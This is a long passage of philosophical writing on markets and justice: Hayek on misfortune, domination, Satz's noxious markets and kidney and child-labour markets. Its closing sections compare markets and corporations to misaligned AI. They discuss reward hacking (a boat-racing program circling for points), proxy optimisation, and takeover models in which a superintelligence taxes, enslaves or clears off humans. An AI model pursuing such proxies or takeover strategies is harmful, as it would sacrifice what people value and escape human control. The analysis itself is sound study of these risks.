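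Hirschman explains why economists who favour markets rarely argue that trade creates friendships. In the perfectly competitive market of the first welfare theorem, buyers and sellers are anonymous, know everything they need to know and have no reason to deal with the same person twice. Lasting ties form in markets that fall short of this ideal. A patient who can't judge medicines herself may stay with one pharmacist for years because she has learned to trust him, but her ignorance would also let a dishonest pharmacist cheat her.

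LaRose and Storr (2023), in *Three Forms of Friendship in the Market*, use Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful to each other, friends who enjoy each other's company, and friends who value each other's character. Badhwar's examples show how friendships based on usefulness can become friendships based on enjoyment, and sometimes something deeper. They show less about civic friendship, the goodwill that citizens owe to people they will never meet. Quill (2009), in *After Philia?*, replies to Badhwar that civic friendship is not a form of market friendship, and that early defenders of markets knew how fragile friendship could be under capitalism. Badhwar writes that markets are open to everyone with something to trade. But a citizen who votes to feed people with nothing to trade needs some other reason to care about them. Commerce may have taught her to be fair to strangers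 without giving her that reason.

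## Whether people can be wronged by a market that no one directs

Citizens who vote to feed people with nothing to trade may be doing them a kindness or giving them what they are owed. If those people have only had bad luck, like a family whose house burnt down after a lightning strike, others have a reason to help them, but if somebody has wronged them, they can demand help.

Suppose Ines has sewn leather gloves for twenty-two years, in a workshop with nineteen other sewers. A factory abroad starts selling synthetic gloves that are just as warm and cost 40 dollars less, and 8,000 of the workshop's 10,000 yearly customers switch. The workshop closes, and each sewer loses 12,000 dollars in wages over the next year. Ines is fifty-one and no other employer needs her skill. She falls behind on her mortgage and loses her house. Nobody intended this, lied to her or broke a contract. The workshop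 would still have closed if any one of the 8,000 customers who switched had stayed.

### Hayek's case for misfortune

Hayek's view of justice implies that Ines has suffered a misfortune. The argument has three steps:

1. Only conduct can be just or unjust.
2. In a market that nobody directs, the overall pattern of gains and losses is nobody's conduct.
3. The pattern, including Ines's ruin, is therefore neither just nor unjust.

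The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hayek's claim that "there can be no distributive justice where no one distributes". The encyclopedia compares market losses to a cleft palate, which is bad for a child and should be repaired by surgeons, but would be an injustice only if somebody had inflicted it.

Hayek did not claim that markets give people what they deserve. Customers pay for results, and they neither know nor care how hard someone worked to produce them. He feared that a government that tried to match incomes to merit would need officials with the power to decide what everyone deserved. If it kept paying Ines as before, it would also hide the fact that few people still want leather gloves.

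Hayek treated coercion similarly in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He argued that one person coerces another by controlling her circumstances so that she must serve his purposes to avoid something worse. If Ines takes night shifts at a laundry because she would otherwise go hungry, she is under great pressure, but nobody arranged her circumstances to make her work there. Hayek made an exception for someone who controls something others cannot live without, such as the owner of the only spring in an oasis. He also admitted that when unemployment is severe, a manager can coerce workers by threatening to dismiss them. The laundry's manager might therefore coerce Ines, even though the collapse of the glove trade did not.

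### The people who keep the rules

Hayek's critics usually accept that nobody chose Ines's ruin but reply that people chose the rules under which it happened. Legislators decided how quickly a bank can take a house, whether workers must have unemployment insurance, and who pays for retraining. The political philosopher John Rawls agreed with Hayek that natural facts, such as a person's starting position in life, are neither just nor unjust, but added that institutions can deal with those facts justly or unjustly.

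Other rules were possible in Ines's case. The 8,000 customers who switched each save 40 dollars a year, or 320,000 dollars in total, while the 20 sewers each lose 12,000 dollars, or 240,000 in total. If each of those customers gave up 30 of the 40 dollars, that would cover the sewers' losses for the year and still leave the customers better off. No government could collect exactly that sum from those people, but tax-funded unemployment insurance does something similar across many trades at once.

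Hayek's defenders can answer that legislators did not know Ines would lose, but the legislators did know that some trades collapse every year, and people are often responsible for harms whose victims they could not have named. A town council that raises the speed limit on a street with a school can predict that more children will be injured without knowing which ones. Even if every driver keeps to the new limit, the parents of an injured child may reasonably complain to the council. Their complaint is stronger if the council could have prevented most of the injuries cheaply, and weaker if the higher limit brought large benefits to everyone, including them.

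Hayek also answered that if a problem is not an injustice, solving it does not correct an injustice, however good it is to solve it. He worried that once citizens regard every loss as a wrong, they will try to win political power over one another's property instead of producing anything. The encyclopedia compares this to a baseball umpire who thinks his job is to make sure the deserving team wins. The players would soon stop trying to play well and start trying to impress the umpire.

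That is a good argument against guaranteeing Ines her old wage, but a much weaker one against guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, which Hayek accepted in principle. Adam Tebble has called this concession a "fatal ambivalence" because, he argues, someone who rejects social justice has no basis for it, though other readers of Hayek disagree. Compassion might be a basis, but then a rich country that abolished the minimum and let people starve would be guilty only of a lack of compassion, which seems too mild a verdict.

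If the reply to Hayek succeeds, Ines may have been wronged by the citizens and officials who kept rules that left her ruined when they could have protected her at a modest cost. The market did not wrong her, because it is not an agent, and neither did her customers, who did not owe her their business for life. The reply works best inside a single country, because no parliament sets the rules for the world trade in gloves, and the voters who gain from cheap imports have no say over unemployment insurance in the country where the workshop closed.

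### Domination without a master

Karl Marx and his followers object that people in a market economy live under *impersonal domination*, meaning that they are subject to the pressures of a social system rather than to the will of any particular person. This objection would remain even if Ines received generous benefits. The owner of her workshop is subject to the same pressures. He may be fond of his sewing workers and want to keep them, but if he goes on paying them without customers, he will lose the workshop too.

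In *Marx's Inferno* (2017), the political theorist William Clare Roberts reads *Capital* as a contribution to the republican tradition, which regards a person as unfree if she lives at another's mercy. On his reading, producers in a market society live at the mercy of everyone else, whose choices reach them as prices they can neither predict nor contest. Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023) takes its title from Marx's phrase for the pressure of economic relations. This pressure works indirectly, through the things people need to live, and Mau distinguishes it from violence and from ideology, which affects how people think. Someone who owns neither land nor tools has to work for somebody who does, so no employer needs to threaten her. Mau thinks competition also binds employers, but he does not see their position as the same as that of workers, who are kept dependent on the people who own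 what they need.

Philip Pettit belongs to the same republican tradition but reaches a different conclusion about markets. He holds that a person is free if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will. A slave with a kind master is unfree, since the master could change his mind tomorrow. In *Freedom in the Market* (2006), Pettit argues that a well-regulated market need not put anyone in this position. A customer who stops buying gloves takes away an opportunity but does not gain control over the glove maker. The combined effect of many such choices is more like bad weather, which limits what people can do with their freedom without subjecting them to anyone's will. Markets can even protect people from domination. If five workshops compete to hire sewers, Ines can leave a bullying owner and work for another.

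Pettit's argument depends heavily on the words "well-regulated". After the workshop closes, the laundry may be the only business in town that will hire Ines. Its manager could demand unpaid overtime or sexual favours, and he would have that power over her even if he never used it. A year's unemployment pay would greatly weaken his power, because she could refuse the job and keep looking. On Pettit's view, the collapse of the glove trade does not itself dominate Ines, but it can leave her open to domination by someone such as the manager.

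Critics object to the comparison with weather because people can repeal a law about property or dismissal, whereas they can't stop a storm. Once they understand what such a law does and keep it anyway, it matters less that nobody designed the result. This objection seems right, but it shows only that citizens are responsible for the pressure, not that the pressure is domination. Part of what is bad about having a master is having to please him, and pressure from the price of gloves doesn't involve that. Roberts and Mau make a stronger argument when they point out that the workshop owner and his sewers might all prefer to go on working together, but none of them has any way to make that preference count.

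### Steering people without giving them reasons

In *Living with the Invisible Hand*, the philosopher Waheed Hussain (2023) argues that markets govern people much as states do, and must therefore meet similar standards of justification, even though their authority is impersonal. Suppose a government wanted Ines to give up sewing and become a care worker. In a free country, officials would have to give their reasons, and she could dispute those reasons, vote against the officials or go to court. Falling glove prices and rising care wages would draw her into the same change, but nobody would have to justify it to her.

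Hussain thought this matters because free people are entitled to guide their activities by their own judgement. Shared institutions shape how citizens treat one another, so their rules must be compatible with citizens respecting one another as free. He did not want to abolish markets. He defended economic democracy, and saw elements of it in German codetermination, under which employees of large companies elect up to half of the board that supervises management.

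An obvious objection is that governing requires a governor. States issue commands and punish people who disobey, whereas no one will punish Ines if she keeps sewing gloves in her kitchen, though she will have few customers. Hussain could reply that people who are about to lose their homes feel steered whether or not anyone gives an order. But that reply may apply too widely. English also steers people, since nobody can make up her own words and expect to be understood, and few people think that English has to answer to its speakers' judgement. The comparison with the state is more convincing for the laws of property and contract, which legislators write and courts enforce, than for each change in prices.

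A more practical difficulty is that having to give people reasons can slow or block change. In Hayek's tin example, manufacturers adjust quickly partly because nobody has to persuade them. If glove makers had a vote on whether to allow synthetic gloves, they might well vote no, and 8,000 people would go on paying 40 dollars more. Codetermination avoids this problem because it gives workers a say inside the firm but leaves customers free to go elsewhere. Since customers could still leave, it could not have saved the workshop, but it might have given Ines six months' notice and some training, which would have helped her a good deal.

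### Greed, fear and care

Other critics focus on how people in a market regard one another. In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes a camping trip on which friends share their equipment and divide the chores. If the best angler demanded the best fish as a reward for his talent, the others would tell him not to be absurd. The campers help one another because somebody needs help, and they expect others to do the same. Cohen thought people in markets typically produce from a mixture of greed and fear, and see others as possible sources of money or as threats to their success.

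Cohen's description fits some of the glove trade, but other motives are common there too. Ines may sew neatly out of pride, and the owner may work late to put his children through school. Greed and fear also exist outside markets. A manager in a planned economy may be terrified of the official who sets his quota and hardly think about the people who will wear the gloves. A camping trip also lasts only a week and involves a few friends who chose one another. Cohen admitted that nobody yet knows how to design a large economy that works like the camping trip, and he regarded that as a bigger obstacle than human selfishness.

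In *Efficient Markets and Alienation* (2022), Barry Maguire makes a more precise argument that doesn't assume bad motives. He starts from a condition for caring about someone. If one of your options would significantly affect her needs, that fact must move you in its own right, not just as a means to something else. He then imagines an owner-manager who pursues profit for an admirable reason. She believes that if every firm responds to prices within certain limits, such as not lying about its products, resources will go where people value them most. Maguire even supposes that she works in a society with fair, broadly socialist institutions.

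Morrie, a loyal and elderly employee, is no longer worth his wages to the firm, but he would qualify for retirement if he could stay one more month. The manager may feel terrible about dismissing him, but she cannot act on that feeling if she is committed to profit, much as a fair teacher cannot raise a student's mark because he needs it for a scholarship. Her commitment excludes care as an additional motive because, on her theory, prices already take everyone's interests into account, and an exception for Morrie would count his twice.

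The manager's pursuit of profit is not a form of care either. A parent who promises to choose a school based only on her child's education also excludes other considerations, but she does so out of care for the child. Profit is not valuable in itself, and a manager who pursues it is not responding to any particular person's needs. If she raises Morrie's pay because happier workers produce more, she will stop when raises no longer increase production.

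Maguire considers the reply that a manager may earn more if she really comes to care about her staff. He compares her to an ambitious young philosopher who befriends an older professor to help his own career and grows fond of him, but would drop him if he stopped being useful. Most people would doubt that this is friendship. Another reply is that markets are like games such as golf, in which players ignore their opponents' wish to win and nobody minds. Maguire answers that golf exists only because people want to play it, whereas someone would still have to build houses and look after old people if there were no markets. People who do such work for profit miss a chance to do it out of care, which he compares to walking through the Scottish Highlands without enjoying the view.

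Maguire claims that efficiency has a downside that economists leave out, though he does not conclude that managers are wicked or that we should abolish markets. How large the downside is depends on how closely real managers resemble the one in his example. Many would keep Morrie for the month, and customers would hardly notice the difference in price. However, a firm with thin margins can afford only so much of this kindness, and competition makes margins thinner. The size of the downside also depends on where people want to find care. Morrie has reason to hope for care from the firm because he has worked there for years, while someone who buys gloves once a year may be content with gloves that fit.

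### Not needing anyone's favour

Defenders of markets see the absence of care as an advantage. Milton Friedman observed in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that nobody who buys bread knows whether a Communist or a Republican grew the wheat. A farmer with unpopular opinions can therefore make a living without his neighbours' approval. Ines did not need a guild's permission to start sewing gloves, and her customers were free to stop buying them. In a community that distributed work and goods according to how much people cared about one another, a disliked person could be in serious trouble.

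The case of Baldev, an Indian labourer, shows both the strength and the limits of this defence. Satz (2010) discusses it in a chapter of *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* on bonded labour, an arrangement in which a worker who owes a landlord money must work for him until the debt is paid, often for life. Baldev used an inheritance to buy his freedom but later returned to his landlord. As a free man, he had worried constantly about who would feed his family if the crop failed or the children fell ill, whereas the landlord had always given them food.

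Satz thinks a state should refuse to enforce such bonds even if the worker is happier with them, because they give one person enormous power over another and train people to be servile. She credits markets in free labour with helping to end such relations. But Baldev's fear was reasonable. He had left a master who fed him for a market in which nobody had to feed him, and no government stepped in to help. People benefit much more from not needing anyone's favour when they know they will still eat if their trade collapses.

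### Judging one market at a time

Satz's *Noxious Markets* proposes four criteria for judging particular markets and explicitly declines to assess "the market system". Two criteria concern the people who trade: whether some of them know too little or have others deciding for them (*weak agency*), and whether some are much more *vulnerable* than others, for instance because they are desperately poor. The other two concern results: whether the market does *extreme harm to individuals*, such as leaving them destitute, and whether it *harms society*, especially by undermining people's ability to live as equals. A market that does very badly on one criterion, or fairly badly on several, is "noxious". There is no exact threshold, and *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* (Hicks 2013) describes the criteria as rough guidelines for refining intuitions.

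Applied to kidneys, child labour and Ines's gloves, the criteria give quite different results:

| Criterion | Kidneys sold by the poor | Child labour | Leather gloves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | Sellers often misjudge the effect on their health | Parents decide and children bear the cost | Ines knew her trade, though not when it would end |
| Vulnerability | Many sellers are deep in debt | Many families are close to destitution | Low while several workshops were hiring |
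| Extreme harm to individuals | Lasting ill health | Lost schooling, sometimes injury | Ruin, if there is no safety net |
| Harm to society | The poor supply organs to the rich | Uneducated adults whom others find easy to dominate | Little |

The glove market becomes noxious mainly if there is no safety net, so the appropriate response is to provide one and leave the trade alone. It is harder to decide how to respond to markets in kidneys and child labour.

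In a study Satz cites of people in India who had sold a kidney, 86 per cent said their health had become markedly worse since the operation, and 79 per cent would not recommend selling. Married women made up 71 per cent of those interviewed. They commonly explained that their husbands were ill or had to earn the family's income, but their husbands or other relatives were often in the room, so they may not have felt free to mention pressure. These people sold in an illegal trade with little medical follow-up, and sellers might fare better in a legal market.

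That is why Satz emphasizes a different effect, which better medical care would not remove. The anthropologist Lawrence Cohen found that in parts of southern India where many people had sold kidneys, moneylenders pressed debtors harder because they regarded kidneys as collateral. Suppose a lender has enough money for ten loans and twenty poor people apply. If none can offer collateral, each has an even chance. If ten pledge a kidney, those ten get the loans. The ten who want to keep both kidneys are now worse off, although they have not sold anything. Satz (2008), in *The Moral Limits of Markets*, calls this the strongest argument against kidney markets.

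The argument assumes that the amount of money available for loans is more or less fixed, but better security might attract more lenders. Satz acknowledges that many acceptable markets have similar side effects. When rich families buy second homes in a village, for example, they raise prices for local people. Many people think no one should be made worse off for refusing to sell part of her body. Satz is inclined to agree, but only tentatively, because others are dying for lack of a kidney. In 2003, more than 50,000 Americans were waiting for one and there were about 12,000 donors. *Kidneys, Commerce, and Communities* holds that the absence of legal markets causes tens of thousands of people around the world to suffer needlessly. A government could meet part of Satz's objection by being the only legal buyer, distributing kidneys by medical need and paying for them only after the seller's death.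 A lender could not then easily use a kidney as security for an ordinary loan.

Child labour does badly on all four criteria, and the problem of weak agency is unusually hard to correct. A government can require kidney sellers to take a course on the risks of surgery, but a seven-year-old cannot weigh a wage against ten years of schooling. Her parents decide for her, and they may know little about the benefits of school, especially if they never went themselves. Satz still accepts some work by children, since families may reasonably expect them to contribute something. She judges the work by whether it damages a child's *basic* interests, such as health and education, rather than whether it is the best use of the child's time.

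Hicks points out that child labour can also trap families who would prefer to avoid it. Suppose a family needs 6 dollars a day to live, and an adult earns 6 dollars when no children work. If many families send a child to work for 2 dollars a day, the competition may push the adult wage down to 4. A family with a working child then has 6 dollars, but a family that keeps its child in school has only 4. Every family now has to send a child to work, and none has more money than before.

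In this example, a ban that everyone obeyed would bring the adult wage back up to 6 dollars, so families could afford to obey it. The economists Kaushik Basu and Pham Hoang Van showed in 1998 that an economy can have two such equilibria. But if the adult wage rose only to 5 dollars, the ban would leave families hungry, and some parents would probably send their children into illegal work with worse conditions. Satz would therefore ban the worst forms of child labour, such as child prostitution and bonded labour, without exception. She would tolerate some other forms for a time if governments make sure working children also go to school.

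## How markets compare with artificial agents whose goals may be wrong

An employer who hires a seven-year-old for 2 dollars a day counts her wage as a cost but not the schooling she misses, so he can harm her badly without wishing her harm. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence similarly worry that a developer may give a machine a goal that leaves out something people care about, which the machine may then sacrifice.

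### What contracts and goals leave out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret the first welfare theorem as a form of alignment, and departures from its conditions as misalignment. Some gaps in what markets cover are probably permanent, because people can't fully trade things such as fair treatment or the care of their own children.

Contracts have gaps too. A grocer and a farmer might agree on 200 dollars for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday without saying what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee every case, because writing everything down costs too much, or because a court could not check whether someone had kept the terms. Developers have much the same trouble writing a reward function, the rule that scores a machine's behaviour. OpenAI once rewarded a program for the points it earned in a boat-racing video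 game. The program scored highly by circling around the targets that gave points, without ever finishing the race.

Farmers seldom exploit their contracts in this way, partly because law and custom supply the missing terms. The farmer knows that a judge would not make the grocer pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build machines that can fill gaps as people do. They also note that machines seem to differ from employees, because an employee has her own goals and needs an incentive to pursue her employer's, while a machine's designers could in principle give it their own goals. But if they give it the wrong goal by mistake, the machine has a reason to work against them, much as a disloyal employee might.

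A market has no goal of its own and does not act on anyone's behalf. It resembles the boat-racing program only in that it has something like a scoring rule. Profit largely determines which firms grow, and a firm's profit does not include the harm its smoke does to neighbours.

### Ten units of output and clean air

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what such an omission can cost. In their model, people value several things, resources are limited, and a machine raises a proxy that depends on only some of the things people value. For example, a town might have 10 units of resources to divide between output, q, and clean air, c. People value the combination at q × c, because goods are little use to someone who cannot breathe, and clean air does not feed anyone. If the town starts with 2 units of output and a machine maximises output alone, the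 town moves down this table:

| Output (q) | Clean air (c) | Value to people (q × c) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first the machine makes people better off. Past the even split, each additional unit of output does more harm than good, but the machine's score keeps rising, so it has no reason to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this kind of process settles, everything people value that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. As long as any clean air was left, the machine could turn a little more of it into output and score higher. They also gave a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided the omitted things can get bad enough. Roughly, any sufficiently large change must leave the world in a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

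In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this condition does not correctly identify when proxies fail. It excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, including the town's, where the value never falls below zero. It also includes some cases in which maximising the proxy leaves people better off than they were. Under Neth's simpler condition, maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now if we currently have more than the minimum of some good that the proxy omits, and if every outcome with only the minimum of that good would be worse than the present. The town meets this condition, since it starts with 8 units of clean air and a value of 16. But the result covers only where the process ends, so it does not tell us how long the initial improvement lasts.

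Real firms don't pursue profit as relentlessly as the machine pursues its goal. According to Alchian, a firm can survive on any positive profit, so a factory owner with little competition might give up some profit to pollute less because he lives nearby. Profit pushes firms in the direction the model describes, and pushes harder when they face more competition.

A price on clean air can close the gap completely. Suppose the town owns its 10 units of air and firms must buy one unit of air for each unit they produce. If air is their only cost, competition brings the price of output down to the price of the air it uses, say 1 dollar. Since the town values q × c, it does best to sell 5 units of air, buy 5 units of output with the money and keep the other 5 units of air clean, which is the best possible split. For this to work, somebody must own the air or charge for it, inspectors must measure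 each firm's use, and the price must reflect what clean air is worth to everyone who breathes it. The town must also decide as a body, because if residents could sell their own shares, they might each sell everything and breathe the air their neighbours had kept.

A legal limit is cruder than a price but can work nearly as well. If the law requires at least 4 units of clean air, a firm that maximises output will produce 6, and people will get 24 of the possible 25 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly suggest stopping machines from changing whatever their goals omit. They also suggest revising the proxy regularly, so that it always includes what people care about most at the time. Neth replies that people would then have to measure the things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. Leaded petrol supports Neth's objection, since for decades regulators had little evidence about lead except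 what the industry paid for.

Profit has another weakness as a proxy, since money is only a means to other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy that gives even a small reward for a means can badly misdirect a machine. For example, a charity might exist to build hospitals and be able to afford one every fifty years. If each hospital is worth 100 points, the trustees score an average of 2 points a year by building. If they also get 3 points for every year in which the fund is full, they will score more by never building anything, because they get those points every year until they spend the money.

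### Staying just inside the law

When the law required 4 units of clean air, the firm left exactly 4. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that a company that maximises profit under explicit rules will tend to end up at the edge of what the rules allow, where a small drafting mistake can lead to serious harm.

LaCroix and Bengio support their argument with linear programming, which deals with problems where the goal and the limits are all linear. If such a problem has a best solution, there is always one at a corner where limits meet. They acknowledge that this is not true of every kind of problem. It fails even in ordinary cases, such as a bakery that earns 10x − x² dollars by opening for x hours. The bakery earns the most at 5 hours, so a law that limits it to 8 hours makes no difference.

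They also argue, in a thought experiment, that if removing a rule would increase a company's profit, the company must have been at the edge of that rule, and they take lobbying as strong evidence that this is common. But the inference works only if profit has a single peak. A workshop with 20 employees might lobby against a limit of 100 because an assembly line with 1,000 would earn more, even though growing from 20 to 60 would lose money. Companies also lobby *for* rules that burden their rivals, as large refiners did when they supported tighter limits on lead. So we can expect companies to operate at the edge of a rule when a little more of the forbidden activity would increase their profit, which is often but not always the case.

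LaCroix and Bengio suggest relying less on detailed rules and more on broad principles that human judges interpret, because people can recognise misconduct that they cannot define. They base this on the success of deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Google's translations improved sharply when the company switched to this method, and it would take an enormous set of rules to reproduce what such a program does. Britain has tried something similar in tax law, where since 2013 a general rule has let the authorities cancel the benefit of schemes that no one could reasonably regard as reasonable, even if they comply with every specific provision.

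The analogy with deep learning is loose, though. A translation program learns from millions of examples, while a court may hear only a few cases a year. Broad principles also make it harder for honest firms to know in advance what they are allowed to do.

### Slow AIs and shoggoths

Some writers make the bolder claim that we already live with misaligned superintelligences. The novelist Charles Stross made it in a lecture in Leipzig in December 2017. Boing Boing (2017) reports his view that corporations are "slow AIs" built to pursue one kind of growth above any moral consideration. He thought technology billionaires who fear runaway machines are projecting onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally run. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Stross wants us to use the history of corporations as a template for thinking about the arrival of non-human minds.

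Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, made a similar argument the same year. In a passage that Tim Boucher quotes, Chiang wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists imagine the world ending through unchecked capitalism disguised as a machine, and so have created "a devil in their own image". In another passage, which appears in MetaFilter's *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he found it ironic that people wanted to build "friendly" AI when society had done nothing to align the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good.

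The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi extended the comparison to markets in *Behold the AI shoggoth*. They started from an internet joke that compares language models to shoggoths, the shapeless monsters of an H. P. Lovecraft novel. Crooked Timber's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) explains that the monsters began as slaves and revolted against their makers. In a passage reproduced by Wash Park Prophet (2023), Farrell and Shalizi write that "we've lived among shoggoths for centuries", naming the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy. All of these are vast, impersonal systems that turn scattered knowledge into useful simplifications. Hayek had said much the same about the price of tin. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, likewise calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow AI".

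Stross and Chiang liken companies to agents with bad goals, whereas Farrell and Shalizi liken language models to markets and doubt that such models are agents at all. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Their view is reasonable for a program that summarises documents. It is less convincing for a system that developers have trained to pursue a task for hours and correct its own mistakes, because such a system seems to pass the test of the tidying robot.

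In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander agreed that capitalism and a future superintelligence would both be non-human optimisers and so would have some things in common, but he warned against taking the comparison too far.

### How far the likeness goes

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky tried to work out how far companies can be compared to superintelligent machines. He went through the properties that would make a machine dangerous and considered which of them companies have.

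Companies far outperform individuals on work that many people can share. Boeing can design a much better aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But many tasks can't be divided up. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its strongest player to compete at the board game Go, but it would not have played much better than that player. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee. Companies also think no faster than their staff and can do little to improve their staff's brains.

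Companies consist of people, who have their own interests and limits. A tobacco company may be completely indifferent to the outside world, but its directors would refuse to destroy themselves to serve its goals. An executive may pass up a profitable crime because she would go to prison while the shareholders kept most of the gain. A company also has to deal with other companies, governments and the public, all of whom are about as clever as it is. A superintelligent machine might face none of these limits. It could run much faster than a human brain, make copies of itself that cooperated perfectly, and gain such a lead that it no longer had to bargain with anyone.

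Yudkowsky was writing about companies, and some of his points do not carry over to markets:

| | Market | Company | Artificial agent of the kind Yudkowsky fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of its own | None | Disputed | Yes, by assumption |
| Speed | Prices can change in milliseconds, production at human speed | Human speed | Perhaps far above human speed |
| Where it outperforms one person | Combining scattered knowledge | Work that many people can share | Perhaps nearly everything |
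| Dependence on people | High, but rivals can replace anyone who refuses | High, and staff can refuse or report it | Perhaps none |
| Unity | None | Partial | Perhaps many copies with one goal |
| Equals around it | Governments | Governments and other companies | Perhaps none |
| Who can correct it | Legislators | Owners, courts and legislators | Its developers, if they keep control |

Markets are even less unified than companies, so they are much less able to plot against anyone. They are also better than companies at prediction. Yudkowsky points out that a company's share price often falls after the company does something stupid, which suggests that investors noticed a mistake the managers missed. Automated trading has also made some markets very fast. On 6 May 2010, for example, American share prices fell by several per cent and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

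Companies consist of people, but that is less reassuring in the case of markets. A company's directors can refuse to press a button that would kill everyone, but a market can do great harm without anyone facing such a choice. Leaded petrol, for example, poisoned a generation of children, though no motorist who bought it had to decide whether to poison them.

### Whether AI is nothing new

One argument that people might manage new forms of AI is that markets and companies are already a kind of AI, and people have lived with them for centuries. Yudkowsky regards this as a fallacy, because a precedent for something does not make it harmless. The record with markets and companies is also not very comforting, since governments took nearly a century to finish removing lead from petrol.

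A society that has coped with slow systems has only weak evidence that it can cope with a fast one. In the town with 10 units of resources, suppose officials review the rules every three years and firms turn one unit of clean air into output each year. At the first review the town has 5 units of each, which is the best possible point, and the officials can stop the process there. If a machine instead converts three units a year, the clean air runs out before the officials meet.

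Stross and Chiang encourage a different conclusion, that companies are the real danger and fear of machines is a distraction. Their account of why billionaires fear AI may be right, but a fear with an embarrassing origin can still be justified. Yudkowsky objects that anyone who calls companies the *real* danger must first show that superintelligent machines would be harmless or are very unlikely. The two dangers are also hard to separate, because companies are building the machines. Chiang's complaint is strongest as advice about what to do first, because governments already know a good deal about regulating companies, and many of the same laws would apply to companies that develop AI.

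Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, drew the opposite lesson in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She took a standard argument for the danger of AI and replaced the machines with companies. Companies pursue goals, their goals differ from what people want, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, companies will take control of the future and leave it worthless. Few people believe that, so the reasoning seems faulty.

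A natural reply, drawn from Yudkowsky's list, is that companies consist of people, move slowly and get in one another's way. Grace anticipated this kind of reply, and argued that if those differences are what keep companies from destroying the world, the argument for AI risk should mention them and show that machines really would be different. That seems fair. Her objection defeats the short version of the argument, in which different goals and great ability are enough for catastrophe. It does not defeat the longer version, but it shows how much that version depends on whether one machine could get far ahead of everyone else and whether many machines would cooperate against people.

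### A superintelligence that would rather trade

The comparison with markets also suggests a more hopeful conclusion. Smith's butcher feeds people without having their good at heart, so perhaps a machine could also benefit people without caring about them. Thompson (2025) tests this idea in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* with a machine that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. The machine can buy the zinc or steal it. It will buy the zinc if governments can punish theft and if punishing theft costs them less than tolerating it.

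Thompson then removes people's defences one at a time. If the machine is too powerful to punish but has rivals in other places, people can move to wherever a machine takes less, so each machine has a reason to leave them something. If a single machine rules everyone, it may still prefer to tax people instead of taking all they have, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Let S be what the machine gets by taking everything this year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets every year by taxing. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on next year's zinc relative to this year's. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

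T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, s = 5 and T = 30, the machine will tax people if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a machine to be patient enough, since it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on how secure its position is. A machine that valued next year's zinc at 0.95 of this year's, but had a 30 per cent chance each year of losing its position to a rival, would act as if δ were 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, and so would take everything at once.

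Even a machine with only one chance to steal might trade peacefully with people. People could produce just enough zinc for themselves and refuse to produce more unless the machine paid in advance, since it cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the machine, they cannot leave, and the machine cares little about the future.

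Thompson's model is a useful correction to the idea that power and indifference are enough for disaster. It helps explain why indifferent traders usually treat their customers tolerably, since a butcher who cheats may face a fine, lose customers to the shop next door, and lose next year's sales. But some outcomes he counts as avoiding catastrophe are grim. He compares the ruling machine to a rational autocrat and says the same reasoning covers a machine that enslaves people and keeps them healthy because healthy slaves produce more.

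The model also assumes that people can produce something the machine wants. Suppose instead that the machine could clear people off their land and use it to produce 50 units a year. If δ is 0.9, taxing people is worth 30/0.1, or 300, while taking everything and then using the land is worth 100 + (0.9 × 50)/0.1, or 550. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here a more patient machine would have an even stronger reason to get rid of them. Thompson suggests that a machine might leave zinc production to people because it had better uses for its own time, but that does not help if people occupy land or use energy that the machine could put to better use. He also suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient machine to limit the damage it does, but it is hard to see what they would pay with if they had nothing the machine wanted.

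### Whose goals the machine should serve

Thompson's machine operates without regard for anybody, but a machine that did exactly what its owner wanted could also do a great deal of harm. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, therefore distinguish two problems. *Direct alignment* concerns whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals. *Social alignment* concerns its effects on larger groups or on society, including harm to third parties.

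The roastery's smoke harms its neighbours. If the owner buys a program to increase his profits and it ruins the beans, the program has failed at direct alignment. If it finds him twice as many customers, it has succeeded at direct alignment, but the neighbours breathe twice as much smoke. Better engineering can solve the first problem but not the second, because the owner and his neighbours want different things. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment depends on governance, which means enforcing existing norms on the people who develop and operate AI and designing new norms for the systems themselves.

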